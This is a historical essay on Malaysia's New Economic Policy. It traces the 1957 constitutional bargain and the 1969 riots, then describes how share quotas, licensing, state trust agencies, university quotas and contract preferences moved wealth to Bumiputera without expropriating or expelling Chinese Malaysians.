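# Malaysia's New Economic Policy: redistribution to the majority without expelling Chinese Malaysians

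## Malaysia in 1969: who held political power and who owned the economy

The Malaysian government ran the New Economic Policy (NEP) from 1971 to 1990. Its declared aims were to end poverty in every ethnic group and to "restructure" society so that ethnic groups were no longer tied to particular economic roles. Restructuring soon overshadowed the aim of ending poverty. Through quotas, state purchases and rules on new shares, the government shifted company ownership, professional jobs and university places towards the Bumiputera ("sons of the soil"). This group includes the Malays and other indigenous Malaysians, chiefly the native peoples of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. The government wanted above all to narrow the economic lead of Chinese Malaysians, who ran most locally owned businesses.

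The New Economic Policy followed riots in the capital, Kuala Lumpur, in May 1969, the worst ethnic violence in the country's history. The Malay-led government neither expelled Chinese Malaysians nor seized their property, although majorities with a similar grievance in other countries have treated trading minorities this way.

### Land, labour and ownership

Malaya, the peninsula south of Thailand, became independent of Britain in 1957. In 1963 it joined with Singapore, Sabah and Sarawak to form Malaysia, which Singapore left in 1965. In *The New Economic Policy and Interethnic Relations in Malaysia*, the economist Jomo (2004) puts the peninsula's population in those years at about half Malay, almost 40 per cent Chinese and 10 per cent Indian. Ng (1998), in *The New Economic Policy and Chinese in Malaysia*, gives a lower Chinese share for 1957, 34 per cent. On either figure, the Chinese were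 a large part of the population, and many of them, like most Indians, were working class.

Colonial rule had left Malays, Chinese and Indians living in different places and doing different work. Gomez, in *New Economic Policy @50*, recounts how foreign firms, most of them British, came to dominate the two export industries, tin and rubber, while migrants supplied much of the labour. The mines and plantations lay along the west coast, where Chinese and Indians together outnumbered Malays. In Kelantan and Trengganu, on the east coast, more than nine people in ten were Malay. Rural Malays grew rice and coconuts, fished, or tapped rubber on smallholdings, all for poor pay. Those with some schooling tended to go into the public service, as clerks, teachers, nurses or policemen. Chinese Malaysians were prominent in commerce and in the towns. Huff, in *Malayan Independence, Malay Inequality, and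 the ‘Bargain’*, puts the average income of Chinese households in 1957/58 at 2.16 times that of Malay households. But some of the poorest people in the country were Chinese families whom the British had forcibly moved into "New Villages" during a war against communist guerrillas.

Chinese Malaysians ran most of the shops, but foreigners owned much of the economy. In 1970 corporations, principally foreign ones, held 70 per cent of the plantation acreage. Gomez reports that foreigners also held more than 60 per cent of the share capital of limited companies that year, while Bumiputera held 2.4 per cent. Chinese Malaysians held most of the remainder, which was about a third at most. Many Malays nevertheless blamed Chinese business for Malay poverty, as Jomo notes, presumably because they saw Chinese shopkeepers every day but not the directors of British plantation companies.

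For its first twelve years the independent government did little to change this. Jomo calls its approach basically laissez-faire, and friendly to both foreign and Chinese business. Its main help for poor Malays was new farmland. The Federal Land Development Authority developed some 300,000 acres between 1957 and 1970. Nearly all the contractors who cleared the land were Chinese, and virtually all the settlers were Malay. Huff finds that such schemes reached relatively few families. Meanwhile incomes grew more unequal within every ethnic group, and most of all among Malays, so a Malay rice farmer in 1969 could envy Malay officials as well as Chinese traders. In the mid-1960s, however, the government had detained without trial most leaders of the Socialist Front and its allies, the parties that talked about class. After that, almost nobody in legal politics described inequality in those terms,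 and debate centred on Malay complaints about Chinese wealth and non-Malay complaints about Malay government.

### The settlement of 1957

Malays established their political power by force before they held it through elections. When Japan surrendered in 1945, communist guerrillas, who were predominantly Chinese, took control of about 70 per cent of the smaller towns and villages and punished people they accused of collaboration, especially Malays. Malays retaliated, and by March 1946, according to the account Huff follows, they had beaten the communists and the Chinese militarily. In the same period, Malay civil disobedience wrecked a British plan for a "Malayan Union", which Malays thought gave too little weight to their political standing. Britain replaced it in 1948 with a federation on terms Malay leaders could accept.

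The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), the Malayan Chinese Association (MCA) and the Malayan Indian Congress then negotiated independence together as the Alliance. The three parties won 51 of the 52 elected seats at the first national election in 1955. Malays made up about 85 per cent of the electorate because few Chinese or Indian residents had citizenship yet.

Non-Malays therefore needed citizenship most, and many became eligible for it. The commission that drafted the constitution, chaired by the British judge Lord Reid, adopted the Alliance's citizenship proposals almost unchanged. The Federation of Malaya Constitutional Commission's *Report of the Constitutional Commission* (1957) describes them as a "reasonable and proper compromise" between the parties. Everyone born in the country from independence day onwards would automatically be a citizen. Adults born there earlier could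 register after living there for five of the previous seven years, and immigrants after eight of the previous twelve. Applicants had to know a little Malay, but the Commission proposed waiving this requirement for native-born residents who applied within a year. It expected most applicants to want citizenship so that they could vote. UMNO's leaders were therefore agreeing to reduce the Malays' overwhelming majority in the electorate.

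In return, or at least at the same time, Malays kept special status under the constitution. Article 153 made the king responsible for safeguarding "the special position of the Malays and the legitimate interests of other communities". The Malaysian legal blog LoyarBurok (2013) traces this wording to the federation agreement of 1948; the present text, which Oriental Daily (2024) reproduces, adds the natives of Sabah and Sarawak. In practice, Article 153 meant reserved public service places, scholarships and business permits. Some government departments already recruited three or four Malays for every non-Malay, and the authorities were already trying to bring the Malay share of taxi, bus and lorry licences into line with the Malay share of the population.

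The negotiators disagreed about how far the preferences could grow and how long they should last. In an exchange printed by LoyarBurok, Abdul Razak, then a leading UMNO negotiator, told the Commission in September 1956 that Malays ought to have more business permits, but that "we should not take away from what the non-Malays now have". Razak headed the government that launched the NEP fifteen years later. At the same hearing, Tunku Abdul Rahman, the UMNO leader and future prime minister, suggested reviewing the special position every fifteen years. The Commission recommended that existing quotas continue for fifteen years, with no new ones, and that the legislature then decide whether to keep them.

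That recommendation was dropped in the spring of 1957. The Alliance had never told the public about a fifteen-year review, and the report caused an uproar among Malays. UMNO's general assembly resolved that there should be no time limit. The MCA at first defended the Commission's version and then gave way, insisting only on a clause to stop Parliament from restricting a trade merely to create Malay quotas. The working party on the draft also moved the article from the transitional part of the constitution to the permanent part. According to LoyarBurok, the MCA's representatives did not understand what this implied until June, when the text was almost final.

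Huff describes a "Bargain of 1957" that gave Malays political primacy, with the unwritten understanding that Chinese business would continue to dominate the economy alongside the Europeans.

Malaysians still disagree about whether this amounted to a "social contract". Ng treats as fact a "historical bargain" that gave Malays special rights in exchange for citizenship for others, with politics and administration as the Malay sphere and commerce as the Chinese one. The phrase "social contract" came much later. The Sun Daily's *The mythical social contract* dates it to a 1986 speech in which the UMNO politician Abdullah Ahmad derived "the political system of Malay dominance" from it. The political scientist Mavis Puthucheary told The Nut Graph (2008) that UMNO invented the contract. The anthropologist Shamsul Amri Baharuddin, in Malaysiakini's *Social contract a two-way process, say academics*,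 regards it as the outcome of several years of dialogue. When the Bar Council put the question to four panellists, they split evenly, according to a reader's letter in Malaysiakini.

The record of 1956 and 1957 supports the view that the parties struck a bargain, but a narrower one than Abdullah Ahmad described. The idea that non-Malays accepted permanent Malay dominance in return for citizenship is a later interpretation. The parties negotiated citizenship and the Malays' special position together, and each conceded something its own supporters disliked. But the Alliance's memorandum to the Commission treated equal rights as the rule and Malay preference as an exception that must not reduce the opportunities others already had.

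### The election and the riots

In the general election of 10 May 1969, half of the Malay voters and most non-Malay voters voted against the Alliance. Its share of the popular vote fell below half, but gerrymandered constituencies helped it keep a reduced majority in Parliament. In Selangor, the state that then included Kuala Lumpur, neither the Alliance nor the opposition had a majority in the assembly.

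Supporters of two mainly Chinese opposition parties, the Democratic Action Party and Gerakan, paraded through the capital on 11 and 12 May, and some of them shouted insults in Malay neighbourhoods. UMNO's youth wing called a counter-procession for the evening of 13 May, starting at the house of Selangor's chief minister. Before it set off, men from the crowd took knives into the adjoining Chinese streets, where they killed people and burned cars and shops. Chinese residents fought back and killed Malays. Foreign correspondents reported that soldiers of the Royal Malay Regiment fired into Chinese shophouses for no apparent reason. The official report on the riots denied that the security forces had taken sides.

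The official death toll is 196, of whom 143 were Chinese and 25 Malay. Malaysiakini's *Unveiling the May 13 riots* lists the other official figures as 439 wounded, 9,143 arrested and 5,561 charged in court. Few historians accept this death toll. Huff writes of "many more", and the Malaysian Bar cites commentators who put it between 800 and 1,000. The police had authority to dispose of bodies without an inquest, so an exact figure is probably impossible to establish.

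The king proclaimed an emergency, and the government suspended Parliament. A National Operations Council headed by Razak, by now deputy prime minister, ran the country until February 1971. In October 1969 the Council published a white paper on the riots, which according to Asia Times (2019) was the only document on the subject in the National Archives until 2001. In Ng's summary, the Council blamed the riots mainly on the income gap between Bumiputera and everyone else, and dismissed the complaints of non-Malays.

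Tunku Abdul Rahman remained prime minister in little more than name until he resigned in September 1970 and Razak succeeded him. Jomo describes the change as a "palace coup" in which Razak used the larger role that the riots had given to soldiers and police. Razak also had the backing of younger UMNO politicians who thought the Tunku too conciliatory towards Chinese business. The scholar and activist Kua Kia Soong argues from declassified British dispatches that UMNO politicians, with the army and police, staged the riots to seize power. Diplomats' reports are good evidence of who gained and how quickly, but weaker evidence of who planned what. Jomo's account, which does not require a plot before 13 May, is easier to reconcile with the sixteen months the Tunku took to resign. In both accounts, the winners were the people in UMNO who wanted the state to do much more for Malays.

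### What the new government could have done

In this report, expropriation means the state taking property without full payment. It is total when the state takes everything a group owns and partial when it takes some. Expulsion means forcing a group to leave the country, whether by decree or by violence that the state commits or allows. Buying shares at the market price is not expropriation, but forcing a company to sell new shares below the market price comes close to partial expropriation, as do some of the NEP's methods.

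In the second half of 1969, Malays led the government, filled most of the civil service and commanded the army and the police. Parliament was suspended. Several thousand Chinese Malaysians had fled to stadiums and schools in the capital, and the rising faction in UMNO believed that its predecessors had indulged Chinese business. This was when the government was most likely to confiscate Chinese property or drive its owners abroad, but it did neither, then or in the next two decades. State intervention grew through the 1970s, and particular Chinese and foreign firms felt threatened by it at various times, but Jomo judges that it generally left property rights as such alone.

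There are four competing explanations for how Malaysia redistributed wealth to the majority without expelling Chinese Malaysians. The first is that the bargaining of 1957 continued, and Chinese parties in the ruling coalition used what they could still offer UMNO to keep the policy within limits. The second is that the government needed Chinese firms to keep investing and hiring, and avoided confiscation because it would have scared them off. The third is that foreign owners gave up most of the ownership that was redistributed while the economy grew fast, so Malays could gain without Chinese Malaysians becoming poorer. The fourth is that the government did not need consent, because curbs on speech and opposition kept the losers quiet, and contracts and licences kept the elites of both communities loyal.

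## How the policy transferred shares, jobs and university places

Razak first used the phrase "New Economic Policy" in a broadcast on 1 July 1969, seven weeks after the riots, but he took much longer to work out what it meant. Torii (1997), in *The New Economic Policy and the United Malays National Organization*, found that Razak's speeches from 1971 onwards gave no clear idea until 1973 of the measures he planned or of what a restructured society would look like. The Second Malaysia Plan, the five-year plan that launched the policy in 1971, stated two aims but gave no figures. The government published figures in a review of the plan in 1973, and set out the full twenty-year programme only in the Third Malaysia Plan of 1976.

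### Aims and targets

Under the plan, the government would fight poverty by raising incomes and creating jobs for Malaysians of every race. Restructuring was meant to "reduce and eventually eliminate the identification of race with economic function". Lim Kit Siang, of the opposition Democratic Action Party, supported both aims in a July 1971 speech, reproduced in Lim Kit Siang Bibliotheca's *The Second Malaysia Plan 1970-1975* (1971). But he complained that the fight against poverty seemed "only incidental" to the plan.

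The budgets only partly support his claim. By Jomo's figures, the Second Malaysia Plan allotted 22 sen to restructuring for every ringgit (RM1, or 100 sen) it allotted to reducing poverty. This rose to 37 sen in the third plan and 47 in the fourth. Poverty programmes therefore had the larger budget in all three plans, although much of the money went on general rural development that did little for the poor.

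The plan also promised that "no particular group will experience any loss or feel any sense of deprivation". Officials who found the early drafts too aggressive had fought for this promise. Lee, in *Malaysia's New Economic Policy*, calls it an overpromise. He argues that economic growth can create new companies and private-sector jobs, but the number of university places, government posts and public contracts is limited at any given time. If the government reserves more of them for one group, other groups get fewer than they otherwise would.

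The best-known target was for Bumiputera to own 30 per cent of the share capital of limited companies by 1990. Torii gives the planners' starting figures and targets for each group. His 1970 figure for Bumiputera is a little below the 2.4 per cent in other official tables. Jomo points out that the planners also assumed the economy would grow by about 8 per cent a year, which would make it 4.7 times as large after twenty years. The last column of the table shows what this would have meant for each group if total share capital had grown as fast as the economy.

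| Owners | Share in 1970 | Target for 1990 | Holdings in 1990 as a multiple of 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumiputera | 1.9% | 30.1% | 74 |
| Other Malaysians, mainly Chinese | 37.4% | 40.1% | 5.0 |
| Foreigners | 60.7% | 29.8% | 2.3 |

Under the plan, every group would own more in absolute terms in 1990 than in 1970. Other Malaysians' percentage would rise slightly, and only foreigners' percentage would fall. The planners set interim targets for Bumiputera ownership of 9 per cent by 1975, 16 per cent by 1980 and 23 per cent by 1985.

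The policy also required that by 1990 the workforce in every sector, and at every level from labourer to manager, reflect the country's ethnic make-up. In 1971 the government had described its goal more loosely, as making Malays and other indigenous people "full partners in the economic life of the nation". Lee regrets that by 1976 it had narrowed this goal to owning 30 per cent of share capital. The earlier goal might have led officials to ask whether Bumiputera could manage without preferences, but the share target only required them to measure ownership.

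According to a World Bank summary of the Third Malaysia Plan, the government planned to rely on rapid growth for both aims, adding public investment to reduce poverty and "controls and quotas" to restructure the labour force.

### New shares for Bumiputera buyers

Malaysia had reserved shares for Malays before the NEP. Under the Pioneer Industries Act of 1965, a manufacturer that wanted tax relief on a new investment had to offer 10 per cent of its local share issue to Malays, later up to 15 per cent. Two institutions, the National Investment Company and the fund in which Muslims saved for the pilgrimage to Mecca, bought the shares and passed them to a unit trust, which pooled them and sold small units to Malay savers. The requirement did not apply to firms that did without the tax relief, and Torii reports a general belief that the scheme failed.

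In April 1973 the Ministry of Trade and Industry set up a Bumiputera Participation Unit and stopped linking Bumiputera shareholding to tax relief. Any company that received the ministry's approval for an investment now had to issue 30 per cent of its shares to Bumiputera. Public agencies held these shares at first and were supposed to transfer them to individuals later. Some people in UMNO wanted to go further, and a resolution before the party's general assembly in June 1972 called for half of every new share issue to be reserved. The trade minister, Khir Johari, replied that the government did not intend to force companies to do this by law. The government checked companies' compliance with the NEP through bodies such as the Capital Issues Committee, which *The politics of affirmative action* (Gomez, 2022) lists among the policy's monitoring institutions.

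A rule of this kind can cost existing shareholders a lot or nothing, depending on the price of the new shares. Each share has a par value, the nominal value printed on it, which is often well below its market price. If a company has to sell new shares at par while the old ones trade for more, the buyers gain at the existing shareholders' expense.

In an invented example, a company has 100 million shares with a par value of RM1 each. They trade at RM3, so the company is worth RM300 million, and none of its owners is Bumiputera. To bring Bumiputera ownership to 30 per cent, it must issue 42.86 million new shares to Bumiputera investors, which is 30 per cent of the new total of 142.86 million.

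Suppose it sells them at par. The buyers pay RM42.86 million into the company, which is now worth RM342.86 million, or RM2.40 for each of its 142.86 million shares. The old owners' holding has fallen from RM300 million to RM240 million, a loss of RM60 million, or 20 per cent. The new owners have paid RM42.86 million for shares worth RM102.86 million, a gain of RM60 million.

If the company instead sells the same shares at the market price of RM3, the buyers pay RM128.57 million, the company is worth RM428.57 million, and each share is still worth RM3. The old owners now have 70 per cent of a larger company instead of all of a smaller one, so they have given up some control without transferring any wealth to the buyers.

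The loss on each old share is the reserved fraction multiplied by the discount. In the first case that is 0.3 × (RM3 − RM1), or 60 sen. At an issue price of RM2 it would be 30 sen.

This arithmetic assumes that a ringgit paid into the company adds exactly a ringgit to its value. If the company has no use for the cash, it might waste it, and the old owners would lose more. But a well-connected Bumiputera shareholder might bring in government contracts, and the old owners could then gain overall despite the discount.

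The government drew a moral distinction between redistributing existing wealth, which it promised not to do, and sharing out new wealth. But when shares are sold far below the market price, it makes little difference to the old owners' wealth whether those shares are new or their own. If the government had instead ordered the old owners in the example to sell 30 million of their own shares at par, they would have given up shares worth RM90 million for RM30 million in cash, and lost the same RM60 million. The promise is easier to defend for a company that is just starting up, because its founders also pay par for their shares and give up part of a profit they have yet to earn.

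The amount of money Malaysian owners lost in this way is uncertain. The official ownership tables value every share at par, whatever the buyer paid, so they do not show how often companies sold reserved shares below the market price. Torii and Jomo describe the reservation of shares and its results but do not count the discounted issues.

### Licences for manufacturers

The 1973 rules applied when a company brought a new investment to the ministry. Malay business leaders soon complained that this was too slow. In October 1973 Tengku Razaleigh Hamzah, who headed both the Malay chambers of commerce and one of the largest state companies, said that the policy was on schedule in the public sector but that the response of private companies had been disappointing. He and other younger UMNO leaders wanted a law that covered companies already in business, which they got in the Industrial Co-ordination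 Act of 1975.

The Act's central rule is that nobody may engage in "any manufacturing activity" without a licence, as worded in the consolidated text that the Commissioner of Law Revision, Malaysia, published as *Industrial Co-ordination Act 1975* (2006). The definition of manufacturing is so wide that it covers people who polish brass or restore antique furniture, according to *The Rights of Manufacturers in Malaysia under the Industrial Co-ordination Act 1975* (1979), an article in the *Malaya Law Review*. Shops and wholesalers fell outside the definition. A company needed a separate licence for each factory, and existing manufacturers had to apply within a year after the Act came into force on 1 May 1976.

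Firms with fewer than 25 workers or less than RM250,000 in shareholders' funds (the owners' capital in the business) were exempt, as were palm oil mills and processors of raw rubber. The government had raised the capital limit from RM100,000 before the Act took effect. In 1976, a family firm with thirty workers and moderate capital needed a licence to keep working, though it might never have needed the ministry's approval for anything before. The thresholds have since risen to RM2.5 million or 75 employees, according to *Approval and Licensing*, a page of the Malaysian Investment Development Authority.

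The Act's licensing provisions require the licensing authority to consider whether a licence would be consistent with "national economic and social objectives", and allow it to impose such conditions "as he may think fit". They do not mention the 30 per cent rule or any ethnic group. Officials took those details from the NEP. According to *The Rights of Manufacturers in Malaysia under the Industrial Co-ordination Act 1975*, the government said that it would impose the same kinds of conditions as the ministry already did when it approved projects. These covered a company's ownership, board, employees, distribution, choice of professional firms, and prices. Torii describes ethnic conditions on a company's capital, on the composition of its workforce at each occupational level, and on its use of Bumiputera companies as distributors.

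A manufacturer who broke a condition could lose the licence, and anyone who carried on without one risked a fine and the seizure of machinery, stock and raw materials. The authorities could also change the conditions later, after consulting the manufacturer but without needing its agreement. Originally, the minister of trade and industry held all these powers personally, and the Act provided no way to complain about a refusal. Parliament softened both points in 1977 after businesses protested.

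On paper, the government could have used the Act to dispossess almost any sizeable manufacturer by setting conditions so harsh that the owner had to close or sell to someone who could get better terms. Business organisations accepted that the state should plan industry, but they feared that it would use such conditions to expropriate their investments. The article in the *Malaya Law Review* takes this fear seriously, but it analyses what the wording permits and does not report any manufacturer that lost a factory in this way.

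The government tried to calm these fears. In April 1975 the trade minister, Hamzah Abu Samah, said on television that existing manufacturers would receive licences on the conditions they had already agreed. The Third Malaysia Plan added that "there will not be compulsory divestment on the part of individual enterprises", and that companies would not have to redistribute existing shares "to any significant extent", which left room for some redistribution. Lee thinks the assurance was odd alongside an Act that imposed share allocations, and judges that compulsory transfers of existing private shares plainly broke the promise to redistribute only newly created wealth.

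The Act was probably a greater burden for firms that hoped to grow. A manufacturer that kept making the same products in the same factory could rely on the minister's assurance, but making a new product or transferring the licence to a new owner required approval. Each request gave officials a chance to ask for Bumiputera shareholders or staff.

In return, the Act gave established manufacturers with a licence some protection from new competitors. One of the government's arguments for it was that no competitor could start making a similar product without official approval, and that officials would consider the size of the domestic market before granting it. This protection may have been worth a good deal to a firm that sold mainly within Malaysia, at the expense of its customers and would-be rivals.

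The Foreign Investment Committee administered separate rules for mergers and takeovers, the Guidelines for the Regulation of Acquisition of Assets, Mergers and Takeovers. An editor's note to the *Malaya Law Review* article suggests that this is why the Act does not mention mergers and takeovers. The committee, made up of senior officials, vetted proposed purchases and could make its approval depend on Bumiputera participation. Among owners, this affected only those who wanted to sell, who might have fewer possible buyers and might have to accept a lower price.

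### State agencies as buyers

Most Malays in 1971 lacked the savings to buy reserved shares at par, let alone at the market price, so the state bought shares on their behalf. At a press conference in May 1971, Razak said the government would set up businesses itself, hold them "in trust" for the Bumiputera and hand them over later. The state bodies that held shares in this way are known as trust agencies.

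Several of the state bodies used to carry out the NEP existed before it. The Council of Trust for the Indigenous People (MARA, from its Malay initials) lent money to Malay businesses, trained their staff and owned companies. Pernas, the national trading corporation, dated from the late 1960s. Most states on the peninsula founded an economic development corporation between 1964 and 1967. After 1971 the government expanded all of these and added others, among them an Urban Development Authority, a food company and, in 1974, the oil company Petronas.

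The agencies ran their own businesses, bought into existing companies, and formed joint ventures with foreign and non-Malay partners. Gomez writes that in the first decade of the policy they typically acquired 20 to 50 per cent of a company. Torii compiled an incomplete count, in which Pernas had 14 subsidiaries and 49 associated companies, MARA had 10 subsidiaries and 12 associated companies, and the state corporations had 76 associated companies, not counting their subsidiaries. The agencies set up or acquired most of these companies in the five years from 1971.

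A shareholder who sold to a trust agency at the market price lost nothing. The agencies later took over the large British plantation and mining companies in this way, and these became the biggest single source of Bumiputera shares. Chinese firms objected instead to competition from the agencies. Gomez traces much of the discontent among non-Bumiputera businesses to the entry of public enterprises into banking, property and construction, where Chinese Malaysians had been strong. A Chinese builder who faced a new state-owned rival still owned the whole firm but could expect to win fewer customers.

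Taxpayers paid much of the cost of this method. By the early 1980s, federal officials no longer knew exactly how many public enterprises existed. When the government collected their accounts, it found 1,148 companies into which the public sector had put RM15.3 billion. Jomo reports that, in the 1987 accounts, 562 of the companies had lost a total of RM7.5 billion and 446 had made RM5.6 billion, a net loss of RM1.9 billion. Malaysians of all ethnic groups pay taxes, so Chinese Malaysians helped pay for these purchases, and Malays helped pay for losses on companies that the state held in their name.

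By 1975 trust agencies held 5.6 percentage points of the 9.2 per cent of share capital in Bumiputera hands. The planners expected the state to remain the main owner of the Bumiputera share. The Third Malaysia Plan projected that in 1990 individual Malays would hold only 7.4 of the 30 per cent and "Malay interests" the other 22.6. The fourth plan lowered the figure for individuals to 5.2. But many UMNO members wanted shares for themselves, not just for public bodies. UMNO's economic bureau took up the question at a seminar in 1976, and the party's general assembly called for new institutions to spread ownership among individuals.

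The government created institutions in 1978 and 1979 to bring company shares into Bumiputera ownership. The most important was Permodalan Nasional Berhad (PNB), the National Equity Corporation. First, the trust agencies and other public bodies passed shares in their better-performing companies to PNB. Then PNB's subsidiary sold units in a trust, Amanah Saham Nasional, only to Bumiputera individuals. PNB managed the portfolio and passed the dividends on to the unit holders.

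The scheme was attractive to small savers because the returns were tax-free and consistently well above the interest on a savings account, and they did not have to choose shares themselves. The government limited each person to RM50,000 in units so that the rich could not buy them all. More than two million Bumiputera had joined by the late 1980s. Jomo doubts that any other share scheme in the world had attracted such wide participation.

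The unit trusts paid dividends to many Malay households, but a small minority held most of the wealth in them. The great majority of participants had invested RM500 or less, while 1.3 per cent of those eligible owned 75 per cent of the units. A family with RM500 in the trust received hardly enough income from it each year to change its way of life. Units gave their holders a claim on the fund's income but no say in the companies it invested in. The fund's managers, whom the state appointed, cast the votes that came with the shares, so control stayed with the government.

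### University places and jobs

The NEP documents contain little about education. Lee counts eight main objectives in the Third Malaysia Plan and finds higher education only in the last. But education probably mattered more to ordinary families than shares did. The government introduced ethnic quotas for admission to public universities, paid for scholarships at home and abroad, and built well-equipped residential schools for poor rural pupils.

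According to Jomo, Bumiputera made up 40 per cent of students at local universities in 1970 and 67 per cent in 1985, so everyone else's share fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The universities were expanding, so the number of Chinese and Indian students did not necessarily fall. But total enrolment had to grow by more than 80 per cent to keep the number of non-Bumiputera students at its 1970 level, and over those fifteen years many more non-Bumiputera were finishing school and applying.

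Families who missed out had few alternatives inside the country. Until the mid-1980s it was very hard to get permission to open a private college, because the government wanted to control access to degrees. From the late 1960s supporters of Chinese-language schools asked for their own university, to be called Merdeka ("independence") University. The government turned them down in the early 1980s. As a compromise it offered to fix the Bumiputera share of public university places at 60 per cent, but judging by official records, the actual share was generally higher until the late 1990s.

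Many non-Bumiputera parents therefore paid to send their children to universities abroad, while the government funded most of the Bumiputera students who went. A Chinese family that spent its savings on a British degree lost something substantial through the NEP, even though the state took none of its property. Lee considers unequal access to public universities and scholarships the main complaint of non-Bumiputera Malaysians. He criticises later defenders of the policy who emphasised its flexibility towards companies and ignored this complaint.

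Preferences in public employment predated the NEP, but under it the public sector grew quickly and hired many more Malays. Jomo finds that the Bumiputera share of public jobs came to far exceed their share of the population. He cites a World Bank estimate that the government paid about 25 per cent more, on average, than private employers.

The government put pressure on private employers mainly through their licences. UMNO was most united on this part of restructuring. Khir Johari, who resisted a law on share ownership, had suggested in January 1971 that factories and hotels might have to employ Malays for at least half of their staff. To create more factory jobs, the government also opened free trade zones for exporters in 1971 and gave electronics companies a ten-year tax exemption. Torii explains that this suited the NEP, even though it brought in more foreign owners, because the factories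 needed many workers and could hire young Malays from the villages. The foreign companies would also import their parts and export all their output, so they would not disturb local businesses.

Bumiputera gained a much larger share of professional jobs while the number of Chinese professionals also grew. Jomo reproduces official counts of eight professions, among them doctors, engineers, accountants and lawyers. The number of Bumiputera on the registers rose from 225 in 1970, or 4.9 per cent of the total, to 11,753 in 1990, or 29 per cent. Over the same period the number of Chinese professionals rose from 2,793 to 22,641, while their share fell from 61 to 56 per cent. The 1970 count leaves out lawyers and surveyors, so the increases are somewhat exaggerated, but the number of Chinese professionals still multiplied several times over. The government paid for thousands of new Bumiputera graduates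 rather than striking existing professionals off the registers, and the growing economy could employ far more professionals of every kind.

### Contracts and permits

The NEP was also meant to create what the Second Malaysia Plan called a Bumiputera "commercial and industrial community", a class of people who owned and ran businesses. To build this community, the government gave Bumiputera firms preference for public contracts, and officials steered loans and permits towards them. UMNO's economic bureau spent much of the early 1970s on matters such as taxi licences and the size of MARA's business loans. In April 1973 Razak asked the trade ministry to study how Bumiputera could gain 30 per cent of marketing and retail trade.

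These preferences directly affected Chinese Malaysian construction and supply firms, many of which depended on government contracts. The firms kept their equipment, staff and savings but could no longer bid on equal terms. One way around this was the "Ali-Baba" arrangement, in which a Bumiputera partner (Ali) obtained the contract and a Chinese partner (Baba) carried it out. Gomez found it mainly among small and medium-sized businesses. Larger Chinese companies preferred to invite retired Malay officials and politicians onto their boards. These directors held shares and helped the company deal with the government, but took no part in management.

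Gomez does not think Ali-Baba arrangements held back economic growth, since the partners completed the contracts. But the public got lower-quality goods and services. The preference was supposed to help Malays learn to run a business, but the Malay partner often learned little. The Chinese partner gave up part of the profit and stayed in business.

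## The view that a bargain between ethnic parties limited the policy

Chinese Malaysians kept their businesses and citizenship under the NEP. On one view, Chinese politicians in the ruling coalition negotiated this limit by accepting preferences for Bumiputera, and in return UMNO's leaders left existing Chinese property alone and honoured the citizenship terms of 1957. In 1976 the political scientist R. S. Milne called the NEP "a restatement of the 'bargain' between the races".

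The economist Lee Hwok-Aun quotes Milne's phrase to help explain the policy's form. The coalition was used to settling disputes through deals between its Malay, Chinese and Indian parties, and it treated the NEP the same way. Craig (1976), in *The Politics of Planning*, similarly reads the Third Malaysia Plan as a guide to the bargains the coalition partners had to strike to keep the political system going.

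The MCA had worked out its terms long before the riots. According to Lee Kam Hing (2003), in *The Bumiputera Policy*, the party submitted a paper on economic aid to Malays in 1955, accepting that the country's stability depended on a marked rise in Malay living standards. It proposed loans from state-controlled banks, training in business and technical skills, land in the towns for Malay firms, and reserved licences in trades ranging from tin mining to restaurants. But it insisted that none of this should harm existing non-Malay businesses. It opposed a ban on private enterprise in rural areas, which would have hurt Chinese shopkeepers and middlemen, and advised UMNO to focus on foreign-controlled plantations, mines and trading firms.

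Much of the NEP resembles this list, including the plan to reduce the foreign share of ownership and leave the Chinese share roughly where it was. This partly supports the claim that Malaysia adopted a kind of redistribution that Chinese leaders had already said they could accept. However, the MCA's 1955 proposals included nothing like a 30 per cent Bumiputera stake in new investments or ethnic quotas at universities.

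The idea of offering preferences to prevent something worse was even older. Shamsul (1997) writes in *The Economic Dimension of Malay Nationalism* that the colonial government set up an authority in 1950 to help rural Malay businesses. In his account, the British preferred this to the risk that nationalists would take over British firms, as had happened in Indonesia.

After the riots, the government protected both halves of the exchange from public challenge. In June 1970 the National Operations Council banned public discussion of four subjects, which Torii lists as the special position of the Malays and the natives of Borneo, the Malay language, citizenship, and the sovereignty of the Malay rulers. Parliament added the ban to the constitution in 1971. The ban silenced Chinese critics of Malay preferences, but it also made it an offence for a Malay politician to campaign to strip Chinese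 Malaysians of their citizenship, which would have been an obvious first step towards expelling them.

### Two groups of planners

The argument over how far the NEP should go began inside the civil service. The Economic Planning Unit, founded in 1962, wanted fast, market-led growth, which it expected to narrow the gap between ethnic groups indirectly. The Department of National Unity, which the government created two months after the riots, wanted the state to narrow the gap directly. Its best-known adviser was Just Faaland, a Norwegian economist who led a team from Harvard.

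Faaland wrote his first paper on the subject within weeks of the riots. In another paper that year, he listed the main features of a national strategy, the first of which was to "emphasize racial balance over national growth". The second, milder item called for a balance of ethnic groups in the modern economy rather than redistribution from non-Malays to Malays.

In March 1970 the department sent a directive called "The New Economic Policy" to every government department and agency, to guide their work on the Second Malaysia Plan. Its three objectives were smaller economic disparities between the races, more jobs, and growth. Where these conflicted, reducing disparities was to be "the overriding target", even if the conflict proved harsher than anyone had foreseen. Taken literally, this meant that officials should keep an ownership quota even if it drove investors away and led to fewer jobs.

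Razak was close to the people in the department and shared their outlook, which gave them an advantage. Ramon Navaratnam, a Treasury official at the time, told Lee Hwok-Aun in an interview that the push for Malay primacy was very strong. At first, nobody told Tan Siew Sin, the country's longest-serving finance minister and president of the MCA, the main Chinese party, that officials were drafting the policy. This counts against the bargain view, since Tan can hardly have negotiated a policy he did not know about.

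Tan did find out, and he resisted. So did Thong Yaw Hong, who became head of the Economic Planning Unit in 1971 and called some of the early proposals "extreme interventionist measures". The final text of 1971 was milder than the directive. Lee Hwok-Aun, in *The New Economic Policy*, credits Thong with adding the words "irrespective of race" to the aim of reducing poverty, so a poor family in a Chinese New Village was entitled to help on the same terms as a poor family in a Malay village. The drafters also added the pledge against losses. They left out most of the numerical targets because politicians in the government worried that the policy was too ambitious.

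The MCA's most measurable success was raising the 1990 ownership target for non-Bumiputera Malaysians from the 30 per cent of share capital first proposed to 40 per cent. The 10 percentage points came from foreign shareholders, who had no party in the coalition and whose target fell from 40 to 30 per cent. The original target would have required the non-Bumiputera share to shrink from its 1970 level of about 37 per cent. On the planners' growth assumption, non-Bumiputera holdings would have grown 3.8-fold by 1990 under the original target and fivefold under the revised one.

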